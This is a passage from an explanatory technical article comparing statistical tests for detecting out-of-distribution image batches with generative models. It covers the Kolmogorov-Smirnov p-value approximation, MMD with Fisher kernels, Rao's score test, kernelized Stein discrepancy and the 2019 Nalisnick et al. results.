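where the terms 0.12 and $0.11/\sqrt n$ are a correction for small samples. For a pair, $n$ is at most 2, so the factor in brackets is at most $1.414 + 0.12 + 0.078 = 1.612$. Even the largest possible gap, $D = 1$, gives $p \approx 2e^{-2 \times 1.612^2} = 0.011$, which is just above 0.01. A test that uses this formula at level 0.01 accepts every pair, however large the shift.

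The approximation fails because it is based on a limiting distribution with no upper bound. It therefore assigns some probability to gaps larger than 1, which are impossible. For two images that probability is 0.011, or 0.037 if the software omits the correction. The table compares the p-values for a pair:

| D | Exact p-value | With the correction | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.155 |
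| 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| 1.00 | practically 0 | 0.011 | 0.037 |

The corrected formula corresponds to a critical value of 1.01 for batches of two, which $D$ can't reach. For batches of three the value is 0.85, close to the exact 0.83, and for batches of ten it is 0.491, where the exact value is 0.489. So the formula would stop the test from ever rejecting at $M = 2$ but hardly affect it at 10 or 25. In the 2019 results, the KS test rejected many shifted batches at both of these larger sizes.

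### Which software used the formula

The formula was in common use. MathWorks' *KSTEST2 P-Value Calculation, how does Matlab do it?* (2015) reproduces MATLAB's code for the two-sample test, which contains the same two correction terms. A user there traces the method to the textbook *Numerical Recipes* and a 1970 paper by the statistician Michael Stephens. Debian's *KolmogorovSmirnov.hs*, part of a Haskell library, also contains the terms.

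SciPy used the formula too. josef.pktd (2012), in *ks_2samp is not giving the same results as ks.test in R*, answered a user who had compared the numbers 1 to 5 with the numbers 11 to 15. R gave an exact p-value of 0.0079, while SciPy gave 0.00378, which matches the corrected formula with $n = 2.5$ and $D = 1$. The approximation overstates the evidence here, but understates it for a pair with a large gap. The correction was still in SciPy's code in June 2016, when Moy (2016), in *KS 2-sample p-value*, asked the library's mailing list where the "mysterious" terms came from.

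SciPy replaced the approximation with an exact computation in version 1.3.0, released in May 2019. Nalisnick and colleagues don't name their KS software, but they based their Glow code on OpenAI's Python implementation, so an older version of SciPy would have been a natural choice in 2019.

Other common choices would also have produced zeros. R uses the uncorrected approximation for large samples, according to josef.pktd, and that approximation can't give a p-value below 0.037 for a pair. Upgrading SciPy might not have helped either, because from version 1.3.0 its default is exact only for sample sizes below 10,000, and the CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST training sets contain 50,000 and 60,000 images.

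Some documentation warns against samples this small. MathWorks' documentation for *kstest2* describes the approximate p-value as reasonably accurate when $MN/(M+N)$ is at least 4, but with a batch of two this quantity is always below 2, however large the other sample is. NASA's *KSTWO*, a routine based on *Numerical Recipes*, should be given at least four data values.

### Testing the explanation

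The KS test presumably used the same large reference sample as the t-test. Comparing each pair with only two reference images would also produce the zeros, because four values have six equally likely divisions into two pairs and two of these give $D = 1$, so the exact p-value can't fall below one third. But the t-test's results on the same data make such a small reference sample unlikely. A t-test of two images against two has only two degrees of freedom and a critical value of 9.92, so it probably wouldn't have come close to the typicality test on pairs, as the 2019 t-test did.

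The approximation is therefore the likelier explanation, although the evidence for it is only arithmetic and what was common in software at the time. It fits poorly with a remark by Nalisnick and colleagues that changing the level from 0.05 to 0.01 made no notable difference to missed shifts in preliminary experiments. Under the corrected formula, that change should make a large difference to a KS test on pairs. At level 0.05 the formula's critical value is 0.8425, almost identical to the exact 0.8419, so the test would work normally. The remark and the explanation are compatible if those experiments did not include the KS test on pairs, but Nalisnick and colleagues don't say whether they did.

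Rerunning the KS test on pairs at level 0.05 would help show whether the formula caused the zeros. If it did, the detection rates should rise to near those of the t-test. Anyone using a KS function on small batches can check it first by giving it two values above the entire reference sample. If the function returns a p-value above 0.01, it can never reject a pair at that level. For a large reference sample, the correct p-value can be calculated by hand as $2(1-D)^2$.

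## How does maximum mean discrepancy with a Fisher kernel look at the data itself?

The t-test and the KS test use one number per image, its log-likelihood. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Fisher kernel instead compares average gradients, which have hundreds or millions of entries. It still tests means, but it can detect some shifts that leave every log-likelihood unchanged.

### Kernels and the distance between averages

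A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two data points. It is the inner product of their features, $k(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns each data point into a list of features. The linear kernel uses the data point itself as the list, so $\phi(x) = x$. Some kernels have infinitely many features, but a formula gives their inner product directly.

The MMD between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the distance between their average features:

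$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \left\| \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\phi(y)] \right\|.$$

The name comes from an equivalent definition in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), which uses the function whose mean differs most between the two distributions. The function must be a weighted sum of the features, with a weight vector of length at most one. The difference in means is largest when the weight vector points along the difference between the two average feature vectors, and it then equals the distance between those two averages.

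For a batch $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and a reference sample $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the estimate needs only kernel values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{MN}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between the samples.

Suppose a batch contains the points (1, 0) and (3, 2), and a reference sample contains (0, 0) and (0, 2). With the linear kernel, the inner products within the batch are 1, 3, 3 and 13, which average 5. The inner products within the reference sample average 1, as do the inner products between the two samples. The squared MMD is therefore $5 + 1 - 2 \times 1 = 4$, and the MMD is 2, which is the distance between the sample averages, (2, 1) and (0, 1).

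This estimate is too large on average, because it includes each point's similarity to itself. Gretton and colleagues give an unbiased version, which leaves out those terms and divides by $M(M-1)$ and $N(N-1)$. In the example, it reduces the squared MMD from 4 to 1. A test can use either version if its threshold comes from resampled in-distribution batches, since the estimates from those batches have the same bias. However, the two versions can react differently to a shift.

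### Characteristic kernels

With a linear kernel, MMD detects only differences in the mean. A batch of (0, 2) and (2, 0) has the same average as a reference sample of (0, 0) and (2, 2), so the linear MMD is zero although the samples have no point in common. The Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

does separate them. With $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.509 within each sample and 0.135 between the samples, so the squared MMD is about 0.75.

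The Gaussian kernel succeeds because it has infinitely many features, and two distributions match only if the average of every feature agrees. In one dimension, the features are the functions $x^n e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ for every whole number $n$, each with its own weight.

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different average features. The MMD is then zero only when the distributions are identical. Gaussian, Matérn and inverse multi-quadric kernels are characteristic and linear kernels are not, according to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026). A polynomial kernel of degree two detects more differences than a linear kernel, but not all of them. Gretton and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

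With a characteristic kernel, MMD can detect any shift if there is enough data. As both samples grow, the estimate converges to a positive number for shifted data and to zero for in-distribution data, so a threshold can separate the two. But this guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and a batch of ten images may be far too small. Kernel tests can also lose power as the number of dimensions grows, which is the subject of *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014).

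A Gaussian kernel may barely distinguish between pairs of points in high dimensions. For example, the squared distance between two random draws from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is about 6,144, with a standard deviation of only 157. If $\sigma$ equals the typical distance, nearly all kernel values fall between 0.59 and 0.62, so every pair looks about equally similar. If $\sigma$ is ten times smaller, the values are all practically zero.

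The scale $\sigma$ therefore matters a lot. A common choice is the median distance between the data points, which *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) calls the median heuristic. Nalisnick and colleagues report that every kernel they tried other than the Fisher kernel needed substantial tuning of its scale, and they didn't want to assume that a user has enough data for this. It is unclear whether they tried the median heuristic, which needs no separate tuning data, because they don't mention it. They cite earlier evidence that MMD works poorly on raw pixels.

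### The Fisher kernel of Jaakkola and Haussler

In 1999, Tommi Jaakkola and David Haussler proposed taking the features from a generative model. They first used hidden Markov models of amino-acid sequences to supply features to a classifier, according to *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009).

The features come from the score with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)$. This vector has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-likelihood of $x$ would change if that parameter increased. Two images can have the same likelihood and still require very different changes to the model, in which case their scores differ. The Fisher kernel is

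$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)^\top\, I(\theta)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(x';\theta),$$

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)^\top\right].$$

The matrix $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix, the covariance matrix of the scores for data drawn from the model. Weighting by its inverse puts the scores on a common scale and removes the correlations between them. *Natural Image Manipulation for Autoregressive Models Using Fisher Scores* (2019) therefore describes the kernel as a dot product of standardized scores.

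A one-dimensional Gaussian model with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ has two parameters. If $z = (x-\mu)/\sqrt v$ is the standardized data point, the two scores and their weighted versions are:

| Parameter | Score | Score after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean $\mu$ | $z/\sqrt v$ | $z$ |
| Variance $v$ | $(z^2-1)/(2v)$ | $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ |

MMD with this kernel compares the averages of $z$ and $z^2$ in the two samples, so it detects changes in the mean or the variance but not in kurtosis. More generally, *Kernel methods in machine learning* explains that for models in the exponential family, such as the Gaussian, the unweighted Fisher kernel is the inner product of the model's sufficient statistics, apart from a centring term. These are the quantities whose averages determine the fitted parameters, which for the Gaussian are $x$ and $x^2$.

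Without the weighting, the result depends on arbitrary choices such as the unit of measurement. Suppose the Gaussian describes people's heights, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. In metres, the variance score fluctuates about seven times as much as the mean score, so it dominates the kernel. In centimetres, it fluctuates about one-fourteenth as much as the mean score, so it barely affects the kernel.

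Users often drop the weighting by setting the Fisher information matrix to the identity, as *Learning Discriminative Bayesian Networks from High-dimensional Continuous Neuroimaging Data* (2015) notes. *Approximate Fisher Kernels of non-iid Image Models for Image Categorization* (2015) describes the matrix as less important than the scores and intractable for many models. For a network with two million parameters, the matrix would have four trillion entries.

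### The version used in 2019

Nalisnick and colleagues dropped the weighting too and made a second change. Glow's score with respect to its parameters has over two million entries per image, which took too much memory. They therefore used the score with respect to the input:

$$k'(x,x') = \nabla_x \log p(x;\theta)^\top\, \nabla_{x'} \log p(x';\theta).$$

This score has one entry per pixel value, so 784 for a FashionMNIST image. Each entry is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as that pixel gets lighter.

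The change saves memory but can lose information. For the one-dimensional Gaussian, the input score is $-(x-\mu)/v$, which is the score for the mean with its sign reversed. It has no component corresponding to the score for the variance, so a test on the average input score would miss a change in spread that the original Fisher kernel could detect.

Dropping the weighting also gives some pixels more influence than others. In a Gaussian model with independent pixels, a pixel with a tenth of the usual standard deviation has input scores that fluctuate ten times as much. If a trained model behaves similarly, pixels that hardly vary in the training data, such as those in the corners of FashionMNIST images, which are nearly always black, could dominate the test. The 2019 paper doesn't break the statistic down by pixel, so we don't know whether they did in its experiments.

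### A test of average scores

Write $s(x)$ for the score of an image, with respect to either the parameters or the input. Without weighting, the kernel is $s(x)\cdot s(x')$, and the long formula for the MMD estimate collapses to

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \left\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M s(x_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N s(y_j) \right\|.$$

MMD with a Fisher kernel measures the distance between two average gradients. Using the weighted kernel is equivalent to multiplying each gradient by $I(\theta)^{-1/2}$ before averaging.

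With a Fisher kernel, the MMD test depends on the images only through their gradients, although Nalisnick and colleagues describe their test as applied "to the data directly", which is true of MMD in general. If two sources of images have the same average gradient, their true MMD is zero, however different the images look.

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, show that the typicality test fits the same framework. If the log-likelihood is the only feature, so that $\phi(x) = \log p(x;\theta)$, the MMD estimate becomes

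$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \log p(x_i;\theta) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log p(y_j;\theta) \right|,$$

which is exactly the typicality statistic and, apart from scaling, Student's. All three tests therefore compare averages, of one feature in the t-test and the typicality test and of hundreds or millions in MMD with a Fisher kernel.

Bergamin and colleagues point out that neither kernel is characteristic in general. They suggest combining these kernels with a characteristic one, for example by applying a Gaussian kernel to the scores. This would bring back the scale parameter that Nalisnick and colleagues wanted to avoid.

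### Rao's score test

MMD with the original Fisher kernel is also closely related to a much older test, which the statistician C. R. Rao published in 1948. Rao's score test asks whether a model's parameters are right for a new sample. If the sample came from the model, changing the parameters slightly should bring no systematic improvement, so the gradient of its log-likelihood should be close to zero. For independent data points, the statistic is

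$$S = M\,\bar s_M^\top\, I(\theta)^{-1}\, \bar s_M,$$

where $\bar s_M$ is the average parameter score of the batch. A large value suggests that the batch would prefer different parameters.

Bergamin and colleagues chose the score test because the other three classical tests of this kind (the likelihood-ratio, Wald and gradient tests) require refitting the model to the batch. They tried to approximate the refit with a few gradient steps, but the updates were too unstable to use.

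The link to MMD comes from the way models are trained. At the maximum-likelihood fit, no small change to the parameters can raise the average log-likelihood of the training data, so the average parameter score of the training data is zero. If the training data is the reference sample, its term drops out of the MMD, and what is left is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \bar s_M^\top\, I(\theta)^{-1}\, \bar s_M = S/M.$$

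At a fixed batch size, MMD with a Fisher kernel and the score statistic would rank batches identically if training reached the exact maximum of the likelihood. Training a large network doesn't reach it, so in practice the two differ slightly. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on single SVHN images, Bergamin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.7070 for MMD and 0.7067 for the score statistic, both with a diagonal approximation to the information matrix.

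This equivalence doesn't extend to the input scores used in 2019. Under mild conditions, the average input score is zero for samples drawn from the model, but not necessarily for the training data. For example, if a Gaussian model has its mean fixed at 0 and the training data has mean 1, the average input score of the training data is $-1/v$. The 2019 test therefore needs the average score of the reference sample.

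### When typicality fails and the score succeeds

To compare the typicality test with the score test, Bergamin and colleagues work out two cases with a simple model. The in-distribution data follows a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Its only parameter is the mean vector, which the fit has set to zero. The parameter score of a data point is then the point itself, so apart from a constant factor the score statistic for a batch is

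$$T_{\text{score}} = \|x_1 + \dots + x_M\|^2,$$

and the typicality statistic is

$$T_{\text{typ}} = \left| \frac{\|x_1\|^2 + \dots + \|x_M\|^2}{2M} - \frac D2 \right|.$$

The input score here is $-x$, so the 2019 version of MMD gives the same results as the score statistic when the reference sample is large.

In their first case, the new data follows the same Gaussian restricted to points whose coordinates are all positive. This is the earlier example, where each coordinate of a draw from the Gaussian is replaced by its absolute value. Neither the typicality test nor the KS test can detect this shift.

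The score statistic detects the shift because each coordinate of the new data has mean $\mu = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ instead of zero, so the coordinates no longer cancel when the test adds the images together. Expanding the square shows that the expected statistic rises by $M(M-1)D\mu^2$. For two images this is $2D\mu^2$, matching the value Bergamin and colleagues give. With $D = 3{,}072$, the increase is about 3,900, or 25 standard deviations.

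The formula gives no increase for $M = 1$. For a single image, the score statistic in this model is the squared length $\|x\|^2$, so it contains no more information than the log-likelihood. The advantage appears only with several images, because the test can then check whether their gradients point the same way.

The same mechanism detects the earlier example of a narrower, off-centre Gaussian from just two images, whereas the KS test needs hundreds.

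### When typicality succeeds and the score fails

In the second case, every new image is the zero vector, the most likely point under the model. The score statistic is exactly zero, and since the score test rejects only large values, it accepts the image. The typicality statistic is $D/2 = 1{,}536$, compared with around 39 for a genuine image, so the typicality test rejects with near certainty.

The table gives the calculated values for both cases and for the off-centre Gaussian, all with $D = 3{,}072$:

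| New data | Images in batch | Score statistic, genuine data (mean ± SD) | Score statistic, new data (mean) | Score test | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates positive | 2 | 6,144 ± 157 | about 10,060 | Detects | Misses |
| Narrower, off-centre Gaussian | 2 | 6,144 ± 157 | about 10,750 | Detects | Misses |
| Zero vector | 1 | 3,072 ± 78 | 0 | Misses | Detects |

The zero vector is weaker evidence against the score than it seems. Its statistic is 39 standard deviations below the usual value, so a two-sided score test would reject it. The one-sided test misses it because it checks only the other tail, which is also why a one-sided likelihood threshold misses house numbers.

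The failure also depends on which parameters the model has. If each coordinate had a variance as well as a mean, the score would include the features $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, which all equal $-1/\sqrt2$ for a zero vector. For ten zero vectors, the statistic $S$ would be 15,360, compared with an expected value of 6,144 for genuine data, so even a one-sided test would reject. The 2019 version would still miss the zero vectors because the input score is zero at the peak of the density, whatever the model's parameters.

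Bergamin and colleagues conclude that the two statistics are complementary, and they combine them into one test.

### What a many-dimensional mean can detect

Comparing whole vectors makes it easier to detect a small change in every pixel. Suppose the standard Gaussian model receives slightly brighter images, with each of the 3,072 values raised by 0.1 standard deviations. The mean log-likelihood shifts by only 0.39 standard deviations. With ten images and a significance level of 0.01, the t-test has about 9% power, while the score test has about 93%.

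MMD does worse when the change is confined to one direction, because noise in the other 3,071 dimensions still contributes to the distance. With ten images, the score test needs a shift of about 4.3 standard deviations to detect such a change half the time. A test given the direction in advance would need only about 0.8.

The biased and unbiased estimates respond differently to a change in spread. If the standard deviation of every value rises by 10%, the average score stays the same, but the individual score vectors get longer. The biased estimate includes their squared lengths, so it rises, and the test detects the shift almost every time, even with two images. The unbiased estimate leaves these lengths out, and the test would reject fewer than 5% of batches.

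### Kernelized Stein discrepancy

MMD needs a reference sample. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation*, developed a relative that compares the batch with the model directly. Kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) is based on an identity that holds for data drawn from a smooth density $p$. In one dimension, with the input score $s(x) = \frac{d}{dx}\log p(x)$, it is

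$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[s(x)f(x) + f'(x)\right] = 0$$

for any smooth function $f$ for which $f(x)p(x)$ vanishes at the boundary. For a standard Gaussian, where $s(x) = -x$, the choice $f(x) = 1$ gives a mean of zero and $f(x) = x$ gives a mean square of one. Data from another distribution violates the identity for some $f$, and KSD measures the largest violation over a class of functions defined by a kernel $k$. The estimate is an average over pairs of points in the batch:

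$$\widehat{\mathrm{KSD}} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} u(x_i,x_j),$$

$$u(x,x') = s(x)^\top s(x')\,k(x,x') + s(x)^\top\nabla_{x'}k(x,x') + \nabla_x k(x,x')^\top s(x') + \mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x\nabla_{x'}k(x,x').$$

Liu and colleagues show that KSD is a special case of MMD with $u$ as its kernel. The average of $u$ is zero under the model, so no reference sample is needed.

If $k$ is constant, only the product of the two scores remains, and KSD estimates the squared length of the average input score. Liu and colleagues warn that a test on the average score alone can miss shifts, because a different distribution may also have an average score of zero. With a Gaussian kernel and under mild conditions, KSD is zero only if the data comes from the model.

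That guarantee doesn't cover the 2019 experiments, because Nalisnick and colleagues used a Fisher kernel for KSD as well. For a standard Gaussian model and input scores, the function becomes $u(x,x') = (x\cdot x')^2 - \|x\|^2 - \|x'\|^2 + D$. Its average is zero whenever each coordinate has mean square one and each product of two different coordinates has mean zero. The earlier uniform distribution between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ meets these conditions. It also has the same mean log-likelihood and the same average score as the Gaussian, so the t-test and both Fisher-kernel tests would miss it. MMD with a Gaussian kernel would detect it in a large enough sample.

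Liu and colleagues set the KSD threshold by randomly reweighting the points of the sample itself. This method is accurate only for large samples, and their experiments mostly used 100 points. Nalisnick and colleagues instead set the thresholds for both KSD and MMD by resampling validation data, as in the typicality test.

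## Which test detected the most when all were run side by side?

The test that detected the most shifts depended on the batch size. Nalisnick and colleagues compared the tests on small greyscale images in 2019. With ten images per batch, the t-test and the KS test detected more shifts on average than MMD. With 25, MMD detected slightly more, because it picked up one shift that the other two missed almost completely.

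### How the experiment worked

The comparison used six trained models. A Glow, a PixelCNN and a VAE were trained on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing, and their shifted data were MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters. The other three were Glow models trained one each on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the shifted data for each came from the other two datasets. Every shifted batch came entirely from one other dataset, so the experiment didn't cover mixed batches or gradual drift.

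For each model, Nalisnick and colleagues:

1. took 5,000 images from the test split of the training collection as validation data, and drew 50 batches from them with replacement to set the thresholds;
2. took another 5,000 test images and divided them into 2,500 batches of two, 500 batches of ten or 200 batches of 25;
3. ran every test at level 0.01 and recorded the share of batches it rejected;
4. repeated the procedure ten times with new random splits, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the rates.

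The t-test and the KS test don't need the first step, because their thresholds come from formulas. For the typicality test and MMD, this step adds a lot of noise. Under Glow, for example, the t-test rejected 67% of batches of ten letters, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The typicality test, which uses practically the same statistic, rejected 69% with a standard deviation of 11 points, and MMD rejected 37% with a standard deviation of 24 points. Drawing more than 50 batches didn't change performance much.

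These standard deviations come from repetitions that reshuffled the images but didn't retrain the models, so they don't show how much the results would change with another Glow trained on the same data.

The models were also small, even for 2019. Nalisnick and colleagues had shrunk Glow to fit on one graphics processor for their 2018 paper, and they reused that design. The version for colour images had 24 coupling layers, the invertible steps that make up the model, while the original had about 90. The small Glow was only slightly worse, at 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.35 for the original.

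### Clothing against digits and letters

The table gives the share of shifted batches that each test rejected. The three numbers in each cell are for batches of 2, 10 and 25 images. The last row is a simple average of the rows above it.

| Model | Shifted data | t-test | KS test | MMD | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Digits | 0.08, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.17, 0.63, 1.00 | 0.14, 1.00, 1.00 |
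| Glow | Letters | 0.06, 0.67, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.61, 0.98 | 0.04, 0.37, 1.00 | 0.08, 0.69, 1.00 |
| PixelCNN | Digits | 0.23, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.59 | 0.56, 1.00, 1.00 |
| PixelCNN | Letters | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.36, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| VAE | Digits | 0.20, 0.93, 0.96 | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.16, 0.41, 0.64 | 0.37, 0.94, 0.96 |
| VAE | Letters | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.73, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 |
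| Average | | 0.26, 0.77, 0.83 | 0.00, 0.77, 0.83 | 0.25, 0.61, 0.87 | 0.36, 0.77, 0.83 |

The averages depend heavily on which shifts the experiment included. Without the PixelCNN's results on letters, the t-test would average 0.99 on batches of 25 and MMD 0.85.

Most tests missed most shifts in batches of two images. Only four of the 24 detection rates for these batches are above one half, and three of those four are for letters under the VAE. The KS test's zeros probably come from its p-value formula. The other low rates occur because the histograms of log-likelihoods overlap, so two values rarely give clear evidence of a shift.

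The typicality test sometimes detected many more pairs than the t-test, although the two statistics are almost the same. Under the PixelCNN, it detected 56% of digit pairs, while the t-test detected 23%. The difference must come from the typicality test's lower threshold, which also raised its false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.03.

**Digits under Glow.** The t-test detected 8% of digit pairs but every batch of ten. The earlier power formula gives the same pattern if the digits' log-likelihoods average about 1.3 standard deviations above the training mean and have half the spread of the training data. The t-test rejects a pair only if its mean log-likelihood is at least 1.82 standard deviations from the training mean, and few pairs are that far away because the digits' spread is narrow. For ten images the threshold is only 0.81 standard deviations, so practically every batch exceeds it. The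 KS test also detected every batch of ten.

MMD detected only 63% of those batches, and it did worse on digits under the other two models. Nalisnick and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it. One likely reason is that the digits differ strongly from clothing in one number, the log-likelihood, while MMD adds up random variation from all 784 entries of the gradient.

Another possible reason is that digits are mostly black. In the 2018 experiments, an all-black image had the highest likelihood of any input that Nalisnick and colleagues tried on the FashionMNIST model, at 0.339 bits per dimension compared with 2.902 for the training images. If the density has a smooth peak there, the gradients around it are small, and digits would be hard for MMD to detect for the same reason as the zero vectors in the earlier example. But black is the lowest value a pixel can have, so the density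 might still be rising at that limit, in which case the gradients needn't be small.

The ranking reverses for letters under the PixelCNN. MMD rejected 36% of batches of two and every larger batch, while none of the three likelihood tests rejected more than 1% of batches at any size. The histograms of log-likelihoods for letters and clothing overlap almost perfectly, so neither the mean nor the shape reveals the shift. The t-test's rejection rates round to zero, below the 1% expected for ordinary batches, which suggests that the letters' log-likelihoods are slightly less spread out than those of the clothing.

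Nalisnick and colleagues say MMD succeeded because it uses the images themselves. More precisely, the average gradient must differ between letters and clothing even though the likelihoods match.

It is less clear what those gradients measured. The 2018 PixelCNN predicted each pixel as one of a fixed set of values, and the 2019 model was meant to replicate it. Such a model has no derivative with respect to the value being predicted, so standard software would return only each pixel's effect on the predictions for later pixels. If Nalisnick and colleagues computed the gradients this way, MMD compared something other than the full input score. The detections would still be real, but they might not carry over to a model with a different kind of output.

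The choice of model affected detection of the letters more than the choice of test did. Under the PixelCNN, the letters and the clothing have almost the same mean log-likelihood. Under Glow, the t-test's three detection rates are consistent with a shift in that mean of about 0.9 standard deviations. Under the VAE, detecting 99% of pairs requires a shift of roughly 3.5 standard deviations, assuming the spread is unchanged. Even though all three models were trained on the same clothing, a test's success with one model doesn't show that it will work with another.

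For digits under the VAE, the KS test detected every batch of ten or 25, while the t-test detected 93% of batches of ten and 96% of batches of 25. The t-test's small gain from ten to 25 is odd. If the log-likelihoods were normal, a shift that gives 20% power on batches of two and 93% on batches of ten would give over 99.9% on batches of 25.

A few digits with extremely low log-likelihoods could explain this. Most digits have higher log-likelihoods than clothing under the VAE, but one extreme image could pull a batch's mean back to the training mean, so the t-test would accept the batch. The KS test would still reject the batch, because it isn't affected by how extreme a single value is.

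### Photographs and house numbers

Nalisnick and colleagues left MMD out of the experiments on natural images because they found it required too much computation for decisions in an online system. The 2019 comparison therefore doesn't show whether MMD would beat the t-test on the best-known problem, CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The table again gives detection rates for batches of 2, 10 and 25, all with Glow.

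| Trained on | Shifted data | t-test | KS test | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.44, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.42, 1.00, 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.65, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00, 1.00 |
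| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.76, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.78, 1.00, 1.00 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02, 0.18, 0.72 | 0.00, 0.29, 0.89 | 0.02, 0.20, 0.74 |

In five of the six rows, all three tests detected the shift in at least 98% of batches of ten. Two of those five rows use SVHN as the shifted data. A simple likelihood threshold would miss this shift because the model gives house numbers too high a likelihood, but a two-sided test treats that high likelihood as evidence of a shift.

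The t-test still detected only 44% of pairs of house numbers. It has 50% power when the shift equals its rejection distance, which is 1.82 standard deviations for pairs, so the shift was slightly smaller than that. If the 2019 model behaved like the one from 2018, even a gap of more than 3,000 bits was less than twice the standard deviation among ordinary photographs.

How much the images vary helps explain which shifts are easy to detect. The 2018 paper reports that pixel values vary most in ImageNet, less in the CIFAR collections and least in SVHN, and that the differences in likelihood follow the same order. A Glow trained on ImageNet therefore gives much higher likelihoods to SVHN but only slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10. For a Glow trained on SVHN, all the shifted data varies more than the training data, which lowered the mean log-likelihood enough for the t-test to detect nearly every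 shift.

ImageNet against CIFAR-10 was the hard comparison, and the only one where the KS test clearly detected the most. It detected 89% of 25-image batches, compared with 72% for the t-test. If the log-likelihoods from the two sources had been normal with the same spread, a shift large enough to give the KS test 89% power would have given the t-test more than 99%.

A difference in spread explains part of the KS test's lead. The t-test's rates fit normal log-likelihoods whose mean has moved by 0.6 standard deviations and whose spread has shrunk by about a quarter, but the two tests would then have roughly equal power. The rest of the lead probably comes from skewed or long-tailed log-likelihoods. A few extreme values among the ImageNet images would inflate the standard deviation and so raise the t-test's threshold, but would hardly affect the KS test. Nalisnick and colleagues don't report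 skewness or outliers, so this is an inference from the rates.

### Two other tests in the comparison

Kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) mostly did worse than MMD on the grey images. Liu and colleagues designed this relative of MMD to compare a batch directly with the model. Its detection rates, averaged over the six shifts, were 0.18, 0.38 and 0.64 for the three batch sizes. With the PixelCNN as the model, it detected 99% of batches of 25 letters, but it detected none with Glow.

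KSD may have failed under Glow because it compares each batch with an imperfect model. Even ordinary clothing doesn't fit the model exactly, so the threshold, which is set using batches of clothing, has to allow for some misfit. A batch of letters goes undetected if its misfit, as measured by KSD, is within that allowance.

The annulus method works only with models such as Glow that map each image to a vector with a Gaussian distribution. If the mapping were perfect, vectors from ordinary colour images would lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. The method measures how far the vectors from new images are from that sphere. It comes from a baseline in *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018). Nalisnick and colleagues set its threshold from validation batches.

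Its results were erratic. It detected 96% of letter pairs under Glow, far more than any other test, but no digits at any batch size. On SVHN it reached only 35% with 25 images under the CIFAR-10 model and 16% under the ImageNet model, where the t-test detected every batch.

One cause is that the mapping is far from perfect. Choi and colleagues found that Glow placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average distances of 42 to 54 from the origin, all inside the theoretical sphere. The threshold has to be loose enough to accept ordinary images that lie well off the sphere, so new data that lands closer to the sphere passes, whatever it looks like.

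The annulus method also uses only the density of the vector and omits the volume term in Glow's log-likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms in 2018, house numbers had only slightly lower vector densities than CIFAR-10 photographs but much higher volume terms, so the method leaves out most of the difference between them.

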